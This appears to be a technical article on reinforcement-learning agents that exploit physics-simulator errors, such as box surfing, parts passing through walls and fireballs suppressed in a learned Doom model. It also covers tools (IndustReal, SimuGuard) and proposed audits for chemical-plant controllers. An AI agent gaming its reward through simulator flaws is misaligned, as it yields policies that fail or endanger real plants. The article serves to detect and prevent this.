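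The agents could surf because their movement action applied a force to them whether or not they were touching the ground. An agent that gripped the box beneath it could therefore move forward and take the box with it. A person standing on a box cannot drag it steadily across a floor this way, because the forces between person and box cancel, but the force that moved the simulated agent came from outside both the agent and the box.

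Dharna and colleagues call box surfing a bug in the physics simulator, but they also quote the original team's explanation, which traces it to the way agents moved and so makes it a modelling choice. MuJoCo computed the consequences of the force it was given, and a shorter time step or tighter tolerance would not have stopped the surfing. In process-simulator terms, box surfing exploited a wrong plant model, whereas the twitching swimmers exploited an integration error.

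A process model can also permit a physically impossible action. For example, it may let the policy set the flow between two vessels directly, even from low pressure to high pressure, with no pump and no energy use.

Baker and colleagues left box surfing in the game, and the hiders learned to lock every box before building their shelter. Their reward kept falling even after they learned this defence, probably because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock all the boxes. A process policy usually has no opponent to counter its exploits, so the engineer has to find them.

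The hiders also found what looks like an error in the contact calculation. When they pushed a ramp into a corner of the play area at the right angle, it passed through the wall, out of the seekers' reach. A similar fault appeared during the development of the video game NERO, when evolved robots learned to walk up vertical walls by wiggling. The developers traced it to a little-known bug in the game engine and fixed it.

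Engines often allow solid bodies to overlap slightly and then push them apart, and some robotics tools now measure this overlap during training. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that reinforcement learning can favour policies that exploit overlaps, false impulses from numerical jitter, or contacts that stick when they should slide. The errors a policy can find depend on the time step, the shapes used to detect collisions, the solver tolerance and the softness of the contacts. A process simulator has a similar weakness if it accepts a material balance that closes only approximately. A policy could learn to operate where the error makes an unwanted impurity disappear.

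Wrong data about an object can also create easy rewards. *Automatically Improving Simulation Physics for Articulated Objects* (Pham, 2026) shows a simulated suitcase whose lid closed abruptly at the start because its joint parameters were inconsistent. A policy rewarded for closing that suitcase could succeed by doing nothing. A wrong parameter in a property package could have a similar effect.

### Models used where they do not apply

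One case outside ordinary physics engines more closely resembles the use of property models beyond their range. Lehman and colleagues describe how William Punch worked with physicists, using an evolutionary algorithm to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between the atoms. The algorithm found a very low energy by placing all the atoms at the same point.

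Presumably nobody had needed the model to be accurate for atoms on top of each other. A heat-capacity polynomial fitted up to 1,000 K can likewise be wrong at 1,500 K. The physicists changed the model to forbid the overlap and ran the search again. The new result broke a different physical law, because the search had moved to another region where the model was wrong. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

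The other case involved a learned simulator. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained neural networks to imitate the video game Doom, then trained a policy inside the imitation. Dharna and colleagues recount that in some runs the policy moved in a way that kept the monsters from shooting any fireballs. When a fireball did begin to form, the policy could extinguish it by moving in certain ways, which is impossible in the real game.

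Ha and Schmidhuber explained that a policy that exploits errors in a neural-network model of a game usually fails in the real game, because it visits states unlike those in the model's training data, where the model's predictions are wrong. The same could happen to the design agent that Reynoso-Donzelli and Ricardez-Sandoval trained using neural networks in place of a process simulator.

### How much the anecdotes prove

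These cases establish that optimisation can find and exploit simulator errors. They involve several search methods and simulators, and in most of them the researchers identified the mechanism. They do not show how often this happens, because the two collections of such cases don't count the training runs in which nothing strange happened. Lehman and colleagues requested stories on mailing lists and chose 32 of the more than 90 they received for a "greatest hits" collection. Dharna and colleagues selected 26, of which 16 were new first-hand accounts. Both collections also favour striking behaviour, so they probably miss exploits that bring only a small gain.

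Accounts of these exploits also change as people retell them. Lehman and colleagues place Feldt's aircraft on a carrier, but Feldt's own papers describe a runway. Dharna and colleagues write that the runaway hiders would always win, while the technology site Packt Hub, summarising the original team's findings, reported that hiders learned endless running only "in rare cases". The central claim is the same across versions in both examples, but retold details are a poor basis for estimating how easily an exploit arises.

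Exploits may be more common than publications imply, though the evidence for this is the impressions of experienced people rather than measurements. Feldt's 2002 paper quotes the researcher Peter Bentley, who observed that developers block each loophole with another constraint and never report the bug. OpenAI, where Baker's team worked, wrote in 2019 that agents "quite often" exploit an environment or physics engine in unintended ways.

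Errors that a policy might exploit are common in some simulators. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) found frequent contact errors in robot benchmarks, but these hurt the policies' performance, for instance by flinging away an object that the robot had placed correctly.

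## Two robotics tools that measure simulator error in each episode

People found many of the exploits in the two collections by seeing an impossible movement on a screen, but some errors are hard to see. A peg that sinks half a millimetre into the wall of its hole looks normal, and a fault that lasts one simulation step can fall between two video frames. Two robotics tools measure such errors in every episode. IndustReal does this during training to stop a policy from benefiting when parts pass through each other. SimuGuard checks trained policies to determine whether the policy or the simulator caused a failure.

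### Weighting the return by overlap

In *IndustReal* (2023), Tang, Lin and colleagues trained policies for a robot arm that puts pegs into holes and gears onto shafts. The gap between peg and hole was 0.5 to 0.6 mm. Their simulator took 120 steps per second, so a peg moving at 10 cm/s travelled about 0.8 mm per step and could be inside the wall of the hole before the collision code reacted. They consider such overlaps unavoidable in simulations with many contacts, and warn that an agent can exploit them to raise its reward.

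Their remedy is the simulation-aware policy update, which works like this:

1. The program picks 1,000 points on and inside the peg.
2. It calculates how far each point lies inside the socket and keeps the largest value, $d$.
3. If $d$ exceeds 1 mm, the episode's return plays no part in the policy update.
4. Otherwise, the program multiplies the return by $1 - \tanh(d/\epsilon_d)$, where $\epsilon_d$ sets how quickly the weight falls.

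If $\epsilon_d$ were 1 mm, an episode with an overlap of 0.1 mm would keep 90% of its return, one with 0.5 mm would keep 54%, and one with 0.9 mm would keep 28%.

Tang and colleagues compared the full method with three simpler variants. They tested each in simulation with five random seeds and 1,000 trials per seed.

| Variant | Return if overlap is over 1 mm | Return if overlap is smaller | Success rate |
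|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Full | Full | 40% at most |
| Filter only | Discarded | Full | 40% at most |
| Weight only | Weighted | Weighted | 40% at most |
| Filter and weight | Discarded | Weighted | 84.9–87.6% |

The ranges cover five ways of counting successes, from counting only those with an overlap below 0.5 mm to counting all of them.

If the baseline policy had learned to push pegs through walls reliably, it would have scored well under the lenient count and badly under the strict one, but it scored badly under both. The experiment is therefore good evidence that overlaps can impair learning, and weaker evidence that the policy had learned an exploit.

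Tang and colleagues do not explain why filtering and weighting work so much better together than either does alone. One possible reason is that discarding a return affects learning differently from making it tiny. With weighting alone and $\epsilon_d$ at 1 mm, an episode with a 2 mm overlap keeps only 4% of its return. The learning algorithm then treats the whole attempt as a failure, including a sensible approach to the hole, and the policy may learn to avoid contact. A discarded episode has no effect on the policy. With filtering alone, the policy earns no more for an overlap of 0.1 mm than for one of 0.9 mm. The seeds also seem to apply only to the tests, so if the team trained each variant once, part of the gap could be due to chance in training.

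The weighting needs to change where returns are negative, as in the PC-Gym reactor. Multiplying a return of −100 by 0.5 gives −50, so a larger error would raise the policy's return. Process engineers would also need to replace overlap depth with another quantity, such as the error in a material balance.

The complete system then controlled a real arm without further training and fully inserted the part in 100 of 120 trials: 46 of 60 with pegs, 37 of 40 with gears, and 17 of 20 with electrical plugs, which had not appeared in training. When the robot also had to find, pick up and carry the parts, it succeeded in 107 of 120 trials. Nearly all the failures in the insertion trials came from parts slipping in the gripper or wedging in the hole. These are ordinary mechanical problems, and a policy that relied on walls giving way would probably have failed much more often. However, the real-world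 results do not isolate the effect of the policy update, because the team did not test the other three variants on the robot and the system included a correction for friction and gravity.

### Later assembly work

*AutoMate* (Tang, Akinola and colleagues, 2024) applied largely the same transfer methods to 100 pairs of parts. Most models in the original dataset overlapped even when correctly assembled, so a policy could have reached the exact goal only by passing through solid material. The team moved the surfaces apart until each pair had 0.5 mm of clearance all round. On a real robot, policies that were each trained for one pair succeeded in 86.5% of 200 trials, and a single policy for 20 pairs succeeded in 84.5%.

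*Isaac Lab* (2025), which describes a simulation framework for robot learning, cites both projects as evidence that policies trained on its assembly tasks can work on real robots. *SPARR* (2026), however, puts the typical success rate of simulation-trained assembly policies at up to about 80%, and adds a second policy, trained on the real robot, to correct the first.

*ConCent* (2026) instead limits which contacts a policy may use. It adjusts the simulated shapes until the simulation reproduces one real demonstration, then extracts the sequence of contacts. Training then keeps the policy close to that sequence, so it has fewer chances to exploit unrealistic contacts. Bougie and colleagues' bonus for staying near familiar plant states had a similar purpose.

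Researchers do not routinely measure overlap in each episode, at least for robots with multi-fingered hands. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 methods, about half of which use reinforcement learning in a simulator. The researchers who reported overlap had measured it in a planned grasp or motion, before the policy ran. A policy could therefore start from a plan without overlaps and still push its fingers into the object without changing the published figure.

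### An engine that prevents overlap

Engineers can also use a physics engine in which solid parts cannot overlap. *Midas* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes such an engine for robots, built with a computer graphics method called incremental potential contact. At each time step, the engine searches for the positions that minimise an energy with terms for inertia, deformation, joints and contact, where the contact term rises as the gap between two surfaces closes. It also checks the whole path of every trial move, so a part cannot jump through a wall between one position and the next.

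Chen and colleagues trained one policy in Midas and another in Bullet, an open-source engine, to lower a peg into a container. The peg's radius was 35 mm and the hole's was 40 mm. Each policy earned reward for moving the peg downwards inside the container, plus a bonus of 100 to 200 for reaching the target depth. After about 20 rounds of training, the success rate was over 90% in Midas and about 75% in Bullet.

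The simulators differed more in the pegs' final positions. A real peg in this hole can be at most 5 mm off centre. In Bullet, 95% of the pegs recorded as successfully inserted were further off than that, so they overlapped the wall of the hole, yet the policy still received its bonus. In Midas, every peg stayed within the 5 mm. The Bullet figure is closer to a measured rate of exploitation than any of the anecdotes. However, Chen and colleagues did not run the Bullet policy in Midas, which would have shown whether it could also insert the peg properly.

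With a 39 mm peg, which left a gap of 1 mm, a policy trained in Midas succeeded in 85% of tests and one trained in Bullet succeeded in 2 of 100. Chen and colleagues attribute Bullet's failure to fit a 9 mm beam into a 10 mm notch to its default collision margin of 1 mm. The same margin may have blocked the larger peg. If so, Bullet's contact errors increased the policy's reward in the easy task and prevented it from learning the hard one.

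The Midas study included no real robot. *Embedded IPC* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2024) presents a faster version of the contact method for soft objects that uses fewer variables. This version still guarantees that objects do not overlap, for any material stiffness or time step.

### Recording every physics step

Many robot benchmarks run on PhysX, NVIDIA's physics engine, or on MuJoCo, and neither engine guarantees that objects will not overlap. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* compared both with Rigid IPC, an engine from the same family as Midas, on 13 difficult contact scenes. Rigid IPC and MuJoCo produced no impossible speeds, but in PhysX a heavy cube landed on a light one and launched it at 63 m/s, almost five times the speed free fall could have produced.

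The same paper, from October 2026, introduces SimuGuard, a tool that attaches to a benchmark's own test program. It records the commands to the robot's joints before every physics step, and the position and velocity of every object and all contacts between them after the step. In one check, 59 objects followed exactly the same paths with the tool on and off.

In one episode, a robot placed a can in a basket and let go. The can's speed then jumped from 0.2 to 22 m/s in a single 4-millisecond step, although no part of the robot was touching it. The can flew out, and the benchmark recorded a failure by the policy.

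SimuGuard looks for such events in three stages. It first flags an object that has recently touched something, is moving faster than 0.5 m/s, and has changed velocity by at least 0.35 m/s within one step. Gravity alone would change the velocity by only 0.04 m/s per step. The object must also travel at least 4 cm soon afterwards, either in free flight or in violent contact with its container.

The second stage removes ordinary falls. An object that drops 10 cm reaches about 1.4 m/s, so SimuGuard keeps the event only if the object moved faster than 1.5 times that speed, or about 2.1 m/s. The third stage removes objects that the robot moved indirectly, such as bread in a basket that the robot pushed across the floor.

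The detector's accuracy varied greatly between benchmarks. On the can task, five robotics engineers judged 37 of 40 flagged events physically implausible. On two other benchmarks, human review confirmed only 26% and 30% of flagged episodes, although it found one missed error in 200 unflagged episodes. The researchers therefore use the detector on those two benchmarks to select episodes for a person to check.

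### Exact replay and the 2 cm error

To diagnose why an object flew away, SimuGuard rebuilds the scene from its random seed and repeats the recorded commands from the first step. It cannot load a saved state from the middle of an episode because PhysX keeps hidden information about contacts. After such a restart, objects drifted millimetres to centimetres off their recorded paths.

MuJoCo keeps the previous solution as a starting guess for the next one. In tests on LIBERO, a benchmark that uses MuJoCo, SimuGuard restored that guess wherever the benchmark had altered it, and all 400 replays matched their recordings exactly. Without this step, none of 33 replays did. A process simulator that starts each flash calculation from the previous answer would also need that answer restored for exact replay.

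SimuGuard can then repeat an episode with one solver setting changed. When the researchers changed a setting from the first step, even failures without an artifact sometimes became successes, so they could not identify a cause from the results. They instead made the change 0.1 seconds before the first artifact, so that the episode was identical up to that moment. The table shows the results for 21 failed attempts with the can. The speeds also include 16 successful attempts that contained an artifact.

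| Change | Failures that became successes | Median top speed of the can |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the speed at which PhysX separates objects to 1 m/s | 18 of 21 | 1.4 m/s |
| Make the can ten times heavier | 14 of 21 | 3.7 m/s |
| Use more solver iterations | 12 of 21 | 11.2 m/s |

Increasing the number of solver iterations helped least. In a separate test that started with the can overlapping the basket, it nearly doubled the can's exit speed, from 8.8 to 16.8 m/s, presumably because the extra iterations made PhysX remove the overlap more thoroughly.

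PhysX reported a false overlap between the can and the basket wall, with a median depth of 21.5 mm over 99 artifacts. In the 35 traced episodes, the pieces of can and basket were actually a median of 15 mm apart. PhysX tried to remove the false overlap within one 4 ms step, and moving 21.5 mm in that time requires a speed of 5.4 m/s.

The researchers traced the error to a fixed threshold. To find the distance between two solid pieces, PhysX works with triangles and discards any that have almost collapsed into a line. Version 5.3.1 discards a triangle with corners $a$, $b$ and $c$ if

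$$|ab \times ac|^2 \le 2^{-23}$$

with lengths in metres. The left side is four times the square of the triangle's area, so the test also rejects well-shaped triangles that are merely small. A right-angled triangle with two equal sides fails if those sides are shorter than about 1.9 cm. The basket's thin wall consists of pieces about that size. Once PhysX discards the triangle, it stops searching before it has found the closest points. It then picks the wrong face of a piece and reports the gap plus the thickness of the piece as an overlap.

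PhysX 5.4.0 lowers the threshold to $2^{-46}$, which cuts the critical side length to about 0.35 mm. The researchers ran the collision code outside the simulator on 20 false contacts. The code reproduced all 20 with the old threshold and none with the new one, which left the depth of four real contacts unchanged.

### Failures and successes that contained an artifact

The artifacts were concentrated in five tasks in which a robot places or stacks objects in thin-walled containers. A policy called LingBot-VA failed in 44 of 260 episodes of these tasks, and 40 of those failures contained an artifact. On the benchmark's other 45 tasks, 12 of 146 failures contained one.

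The researchers then changed the threshold inside the simulator and reran the policy on the five tasks. It succeeded in 98 of 100 episodes, compared with 89 of 100 in the original engine, and episodes with an artifact fell from 12 to 0. On 39 other tasks, its success rate hardly changed.

The rise from 89 to 98 may be due to chance. Of the 83 starting scenes that the two sets of episodes shared, the policy succeeded on eight only in the repaired engine and on two only in the original. An imbalance at least that large would occur by chance about 11% of the time. A second policy, HyVLA, provides stronger evidence. Its successes rose from 269 to 290 out of 300.

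IndustReal was designed for errors that help a policy, but the errors SimuGuard found mostly hurt it. An error that throws objects about is more likely to ruin a correct placement than to rescue a bad one. SimuGuard also tested finished policies rather than training them in the faulty engine, so it could not show whether training would have favoured policies that exploit the errors.

Some artifacts did help. LingBot-VA had 19 successes that contained an artifact. Sixteen of these were in the task with the can, which sometimes landed back in the basket. The researchers replayed all 59 affected episodes and briefly limited the speed of the ejected object. With this change, 21 of the 40 failures became successes and 10 of the 19 successes became failures. In training, the accidental landings would have earned the same reward as careful placements.

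Each tool could miss errors that the other finds. IndustReal calculates overlap from the shapes and positions of the parts, so it would correctly report no overlap between the can and the basket wall but would not detect PhysX's false contact. SimuGuard checks for sudden movement, so it would miss a peg that slid slowly through a wall, and it needed a separate rule for objects that stick to an open gripper.

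### Replaying actions and letting the policy act afresh

*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* uses two kinds of test, replays and new closed-loop runs. A replay repeats the recorded actions regardless of how the changed simulator responds. In a new closed-loop run, the policy observes the changed simulator and chooses its own actions. The rise from 89 to 98 successes comes from the new closed-loop runs.

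| | Replay | New closed-loop run |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | The actions | The policy |
| Question answered | Would these actions have worked without the error? | How well does the policy perform without the error? |
| Main weakness | Later actions may no longer suit the situation | Results also vary by chance |

Chance had a large effect on the reruns. The researchers restarted each of the 21 failures with the can from one second before the artifact and let the policy take over. With the physics unchanged, the policy succeeded in 10 of them because it chose slightly different actions. Capping the can's speed raised that to 15. One successful rerun is therefore poor evidence that the artifact caused the original failure.

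Replays can also wrongly suggest an exploit. The corrected threshold slightly changes ordinary contacts, including those in a normal grasp. In full replays on the repaired engine, 27 of 197 successes without a detected artifact became failures. The robot repeated its recorded movements even after the object had shifted slightly, whereas a policy choosing new actions could have adjusted. A lower return in a replay is therefore not enough to prove an exploit, especially if the correction takes effect long before the suspicious event.

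The hypothetical column whose purity froze at a good value shows why an engineer might want both tests. When the flash calculation failed, the policy could shut off the steam and earn 10 per step instead of 6. In a replay with a working flash, the steam stays off, the purity falls and the income drops to zero, which exposes the false income. In a new run, the policy responds to the falling purity by turning the steam back on, and earns close to 6. The new run better predicts what the policy would earn on the plant, but on its own it could make the exploit look like an ordinary loss of performance.

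## Checking a process controller for simulator exploits before transfer

Replays and new closed-loop runs can also test a controller for a chemical plant, but an engineer must first know which settings to change and which episodes to examine. The table includes both tests in a longer sequence, with the less demanding checks mostly first. No known published project has run the whole sequence on a process controller. "Proposed" marks a use that has no known precedent in process control and is based on analogy with robotics or numerical computing.

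| Check | Catches | Misses | Cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log solver status, residuals and range violations | Failed or retried calculations, extrapolated properties | Wrong answers marked as converged | Very low | Standard tools; proposed for policy training |
| Close mass and energy balances | Material or energy from nowhere | Errors that conserve both | Low | Standard for some training simulators; proposed for policies |
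| Replay actions with smaller steps and tighter tolerances | Time-step errors, loose convergence | Wrong flash solutions, bad property data | A few times the cost of the original episodes | Standard numerical advice; replay borrowed from robotics |
| Recompute flashes with a stability test | False and missed phase splits | Errors in the energy model | Moderate | Standard in thermodynamics; proposed for policies |
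| Change the property package | Extrapolation, missing parameters | Errors in shared data | Moderate | Proposed |
| Change the simulator | Faults in one program's code | Shared data and assumptions | High | Occasional industrial practice |
| Run the policy afresh under each change | Lost performance | The cause of the loss | Moderate | Standard in robotics |
| Inspect the best episodes | Behaviour nobody thought to measure | Small gains spread over every episode | Hours of an engineer's time | Informal practice in robotics; proposed here for plants |
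| Use an operator training simulator, then advisory mode | Errors that operators or the plant expose | States that operators never allow | Months | Industrial practice |

### Logs and balance audits

At each time step, the training program should save each solver's status, iteration count and residuals (the errors left in the equations when the solver stopped). It should also save every retry with its tolerance, and any property calculated outside its fitted range. Saving twenty numbers per step takes only 8 megabytes for a 50,000-step training run.

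Process-modelling software already supplies much of this information. The *External Optimizer Integration Guide* for NeqSim, an open-source process simulator, describes evaluations that return separate flags for convergence and feasibility, along with the margin on each constraint. An engineer needs both flags to distinguish a correct calculation of an overheated vessel from a calculation that did not converge. IDAES's *Model Diagnostic Functions* includes a function that lists values outside their valid range. The ranges are stored with the model, so the function cannot flag a property whose range nobody entered.

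A log of the steps that use extrapolated properties is easier to interpret next to one from a conventional controller. If 2% of steps use an extrapolated property under the conventional controller and 30% do under the policy, the policy has moved the process to conditions where the simulator is less reliable. This difference does not prove an exploit, but the log shows which properties to check.

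A balance audit looks for material or energy that the simulator has created or destroyed. For a flash drum without reactions, the amount of component $i$ that has appeared from nowhere by time $T$ is

$$e_i = N_i(T) - N_i(0) - \int_0^T (F z_i - L x_i - G y_i)\,dt$$

The audit should calculate this error at each step and add up the absolute values, because errors of opposite sign can cancel. They did in the drained vessel whose simulated purity jumped between 0 and 1, where the absolute errors over 100 steps add up to 100 kmol, a tenth of the material that passed through the vessel.

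The acceptable error depends on how much the policy appears to increase profit. Suppose a plant under conventional control sells 57,600 kmol per episode at 100 per kmol and spends 90% of the revenue, leaving a profit of 576,000. A policy that raises profit by 8% gains 46,080, which is the revenue from 461 kmol, or 0.8% of the plant's output. A material balance that closes to within 1% could therefore contain an error worth more than the policy's entire gain.

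Standards for simulators that train people allow larger errors. *Nuclear Power Plant Simulators for Use in Operator Training* (1980), a draft revision of an American Nuclear Society standard, requires simulators to satisfy the main mass and energy balances but lets computed values drift by up to 2% in an hour of steady operation at full power. A trainee might never notice such a drift, but a 2% error in the example plant's output would be worth 2.5 times the policy's gain.

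A balance can close even when the simulation is wrong. Euler's method finds the new contents of a vessel by adding the net inflow over the step, so the simulator's records balance exactly even if the step is far too long. A balance audit is better at finding clamped values, unconverged recycle loops and units that use different enthalpy formulas for the same stream.

In *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*, Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael (2026) tested a related method on a simulated pendulum and a robot arm. They introduced 15 faults, such as a wrong mass or a missing term in the equations of motion, and checked relations that a correct simulator must satisfy, including conservation of energy. With noise-free data, the method detected all 15 faults and identified which relation each one broke.

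In Acrobot, a two-link pendulum, the integrator's energy error at the standard time step of 0.2 seconds hid even a 30% error in a link's mass from an energy check. At 0.05 seconds, the check could identify errors of 0.1%. An engineer who finds a poor energy balance should therefore shorten the time step before looking for a wrong parameter.

Successful training is not evidence that the simulator is right. In one experiment, Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael gave agents extra reward based on an energy formula, and the agents learned about as fast with a 100% error in the formula's mass as with the correct mass.

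Some software can enforce such checks during a run. Berkeley Lab's *Buildings.Utilities.Diagnostics*, part of a library for building simulation, includes components that stop a simulation when two values that should be equal differ. Stopping the simulation suits a final test, but in training it would turn every balance error into a failed episode, and the engineer would have to choose a penalty for failure. Logging the error is usually safer during training.

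### Replays with finer settings

The *Frequently Asked Questions* for SUNDIALS, a family of numerical solvers, recommends a tolerance 100 times tighter than the accuracy wanted, because errors build up from step to step. A purity accurate to 0.01% would need a relative tolerance of about $10^{-6}$. The document also recommends a few trial runs to see how the results change as the tolerance shrinks. A trained policy can be checked the same way, by replaying its actions in the simulator at tighter tolerances and comparing the results.

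In a simulator with fixed steps, the engineer can halve the step several times and compare the returns. The accumulated error of Euler's method is roughly proportional to the step length once the steps are short enough. Suppose a policy's actions give a return of 108 with the training step, 104.25 with half that step and 102.375 with a quarter. The return fell by 3.75 and then by 1.875. If the falls keep halving, they will total another 1.875, so the return will approach 100.5. If they do not halve, the steps may still be too long, or the return may depend on a sudden event, such as a purity crossing a price threshold.

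According to the same documentation, setting negative values to zero inside the model's state can make the calculation unstable, and programmers should use tighter absolute tolerances instead. An engineer who finds such a clamp in the simulator's code should test it separately, because a smaller step may remove the symptom without fixing the faulty code.

Tight tolerances slow training, but the engineer can train with loose ones and use tight ones for the check. In a test in the documentation of Nmag, a simulator for magnetic materials, tightening the tolerance from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-6}$ multiplied the computing time by 2.6. If a process simulator slowed down by the same factor, replaying 100 of about 830 training episodes at the tighter tolerance would add 31% to training's computing time, while running all of the training at that tolerance would add 160%. Very loose tolerances also took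 longer in the Nmag test, so loosening them does not always save time.

A replay needs the same disturbances as the original episode and the same starting guesses for the flash calculations. Even then, it can mislead if the process is unstable. A reactor that needs constant correction to avoid overheating will drift from its recorded path after a tiny change, because the replayed cooling no longer suits the actual temperature.

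Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael compared software releases on an inverted double pendulum. After one step, the results differed by at most $2.2\times10^{-16}$, which is ordinary rounding error. The difference then grew tenfold every 32 steps until some pairs of releases differed by about 10, although the simulated physics was identical. They therefore judged each pair by the difference after the first step.

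For an unstable reactor, an engineer can replay the run with its original settings until just before a suspicious gain in reward, then change the setting and compare a short stretch with the original run. If the change alters the temperature by one part in 10,000 and the difference grows tenfold every 30 steps, it will be one part in 1,000 after 30 steps but one part in 10 after 90. To judge a whole episode, the engineer should let the policy respond and average many runs.

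### Flash solutions, property packages and other simulators

The engineer should recompute the flashes at states the policy visited, using fresh starting points and a stability test, because a tighter tolerance will not correct a false phase split. Running 100 episodes of 60 steps gives 6,000 states to check. A six-component mixture needs eight searches at each state, or 48,000 in total, about an eighth of the number needed to test every step of a 50,000-step training run. The engineer can then recalculate the reward with the correct phases to see how much of it came from the error.

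The stability test relies on the property package, so the next step is to change the package. A different equation of state is not enough if both packages take their heat capacities or interaction parameters from the same databank. Where the two packages disagree, laboratory measurements can show which is right. If nobody has measured the mixture at those conditions, a high simulated profit there is a reason to collect data before transferring the policy.

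Shared data is also a problem when an engineer replaces the whole simulator, as Shell did. The engineer should list what the two programs share and check those parts against plant records or measurements.

A second simulator may also be an unreliable check on the policy. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examined neural networks that predict a walking robot's motion. Singh made 18 adjusted copies of one published network, and all of them predicted the test physics more accurately than the original did, both one step and eight steps ahead. Yet 13 of the copies produced policies that failed, while the original produced policies that walked.

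In a secondary test, running a trusted walking policy inside each network was a good way to rank the networks by the quality of the policies they would produce. Singh used one robot and one gait, all in simulation, but the result suggests that a sensible first test for a second process simulator is to run the plant's existing controller in it and compare the result with plant records.

### Comparing the policy with a conventional controller

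Changing the simulator usually changes every controller's score, so a lower score alone does not show that the policy depends on simulator errors. Testing a conventional controller under the same change gives an estimate of the ordinary effect. A PID controller with the plant's existing settings is a good choice because it has not been tuned over thousands of simulated episodes. An optimiser that uses the simulator's own model is less suitable because it can also exploit that model's errors.

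Let $P_0$ and $C_0$ be the scores of the policy and the conventional controller under the training settings, and $P_1$ and $C_1$ their scores under a changed setting. The loss of lead is

$$\Delta = (P_0 - C_0) - (P_1 - C_1)$$

A workable rule is:

1. Choose the changes and thresholds before seeing any results.
2. Run both controllers afresh under each setting, with the same starting states, disturbances and measurement noise.
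3. Flag the policy if it loses more than half its lead, and if $\Delta$ is also clearly larger than the change in the conventional controller's score and the scatter between episodes.
4. Use the lead under the most accurate settings to decide whether the policy is worth transferring.

The threshold of one half is a judgement, and a plant with thin profit margins may need a stricter one. The rule uses differences because percentages become misleading when scores are negative or close to zero.

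Suppose the conventional controller scores 100 under the training settings and the policy scores 108, a lead of 8%. With smaller steps and tighter tolerances, the conventional controller scores 99.5 and the policy about 100.5, a lead of 1%. The lead has fallen by 7 percentage points, so $\Delta$ is 7, and seven-eighths of the original lead depended on the training settings.

If $\Delta$ had a standard deviation of 4 points across 20 paired episodes, the standard error of its mean would be about 0.9 points. A mean loss of 7 points would then be far too large to be chance, and the rule would flag the policy.

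If the refined settings had instead cut both scores by 7%, the policy would have scored 100.4 against 93 and still led by 8%. The training settings would have been too crude to estimate profit, but the policy's advantage would not have depended on them.

The flag shows only that something in the original settings favoured the policy. The policy may have learned an exploit, or it may have learned accurate timing for a simulated valve that responds slightly too slowly, and lost its lead because that timing no longer fits. The refined simulator may also have a fault, such as extra convergence failures that trigger penalties near the policy's preferred conditions. If the random streams are not separate, the change in settings may have produced harder disturbances.

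To find the cause, the engineer can change the time step, tolerance and flash algorithm one at a time and find when the rewards first differ. If the simulator creates material at that moment and the policy is rewarded for it, this is strong evidence of an exploit. If the balances close and the policy regains its lead after brief retraining at the refined settings, bad timing is more likely.

A policy can also pass the test while exploiting an error. Both controllers might sell the same vapour that the simulator creates by mistake, which would leave the policy's lead over the other controller unchanged. Or every version of the simulator might contain the same wrong heat capacity, so comparing versions would not reveal the error.

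The comparison should include safety and quality limits as well as profit. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Robustness via Integrated Multiple-Model Adaptive Control* (Rastegarpour, Feyzmahdavian and Isaksson) describes agents trained at ABB for a simulated stirred reactor. They were tested on a second version of the simulation, with a different reaction-rate formula, that stood in for the actual process. An agent trained on a single model ran closer to the upper limit on product flow and earned more than an agent trained on a blend of several models, but the single-model agent did not reliably keep the product's density between 1,155 and 1,165 kg/m³.

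After a change of product grade on day five, the agent trained on the blend also broke the density limit badly. A design that combined the actions of several agents, each trained on its own model, performed better. Conventional optimisation and control made more profit than the learned agents but also broke limits when they relied on an inaccurate model. An engineer who compared only profits would have missed these violations.

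### The episodes with the highest returns

In robotics, people often found exploits by watching the highest-reward run. A process engineer can instead plot the highest-reward episodes, with reward, purity, heater power, solver status and balance error on the same time axis. It helps to start with the steps where the policy received much more reward than the conventional controller did in a similar state.

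Each large gain in performance needs a physical explanation. If the purity stays exactly constant while the heater is off, the simulator may be reusing an old value. If revenue jumps whenever the policy moves a valve at one point in the composition-update cycle, the timing of the move is a likely cause. The engineer should also replay the same actions with other disturbances, because the best episodes in a large set are partly lucky.

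This inspection could miss an error that understates the heat required by 2% in every episode, because no single episode would stand out. The comparison with a conventional controller could also miss it if both controllers used similar amounts of heat. Finding it would then require checking the energy balance or the property data.

### Operators and the plant

An operator training simulator lets experienced staff judge the policy's response to upsets that rarely occur in the plant, but the simulator's numerical accuracy may be modest. The draft nuclear standard allows critical values to differ from the plant's by up to 2% and other displayed values by up to 10%, so even a simulator that met the standard could not confirm a 1% improvement in profit.

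US nuclear licensing rules, published in the eCFR, require plants with such simulators to test them throughout their life, correct discrepancies and keep the test results for four years. A team at a chemical plant can ask for similar records, especially for the upsets the policy is supposed to handle.

In advisory mode, the policy recommends settings and an operator decides whether to use them. ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa ran their policy this way for six months before giving it direct control. For each accepted recommendation, the team can compare the simulator's predicted gain with the measured one. A predicted gain that comes from a simulator artifact will repeatedly fail to appear in the measurements.

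Operators will probably reject the strangest recommendations, so the plant may never enter the states where an exploit would work. The team should therefore save the rejected recommendations and replay them in the more accurate simulator. If the policy later takes direct control, it should begin with narrow limits, a conventional controller ready to take over, and a safety system independent of both.

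### Making exploits less profitable in training

An engineer can also act on balance errors during training, for example by adapting the simulation-aware policy update from robot assembly, which discards the episodes with the largest errors. But many training algorithms discourage actions that lead to below-average returns, and a policy heading for a poor result could avoid this by causing a balance error large enough to get the episode discarded. The engineer should track how many episodes the program discards, and count them when choosing between versions of the policy.

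Another option is to charge the policy for the error. If $R$ is the return, $p$ the product price and $\sum|e|$ the total absolute balance error in the product, the training program could use

$$R' = R - k\,p \sum |e|$$

Material created from nothing earns no net income when $k = 1$ and loses money when $k = 2$. Unlike weighting, this charge also works for negative returns.

Price thresholds remain a weakness of this charge. Suppose the simulator reports a purity of 95.03% for 10 kmol of product whose true purity is 94.95%, and the product sells for 100 per kmol only at 95% or more. The false revenue is 1,000, but the excess valuable component is only 0.008 kmol, worth 0.8. The charge would need $k$ above 1,250 to remove the gain, and would then penalize harmless rounding errors heavily. Requiring a purity of 95.1% during training is simpler and costs little if the real plant can reach it.

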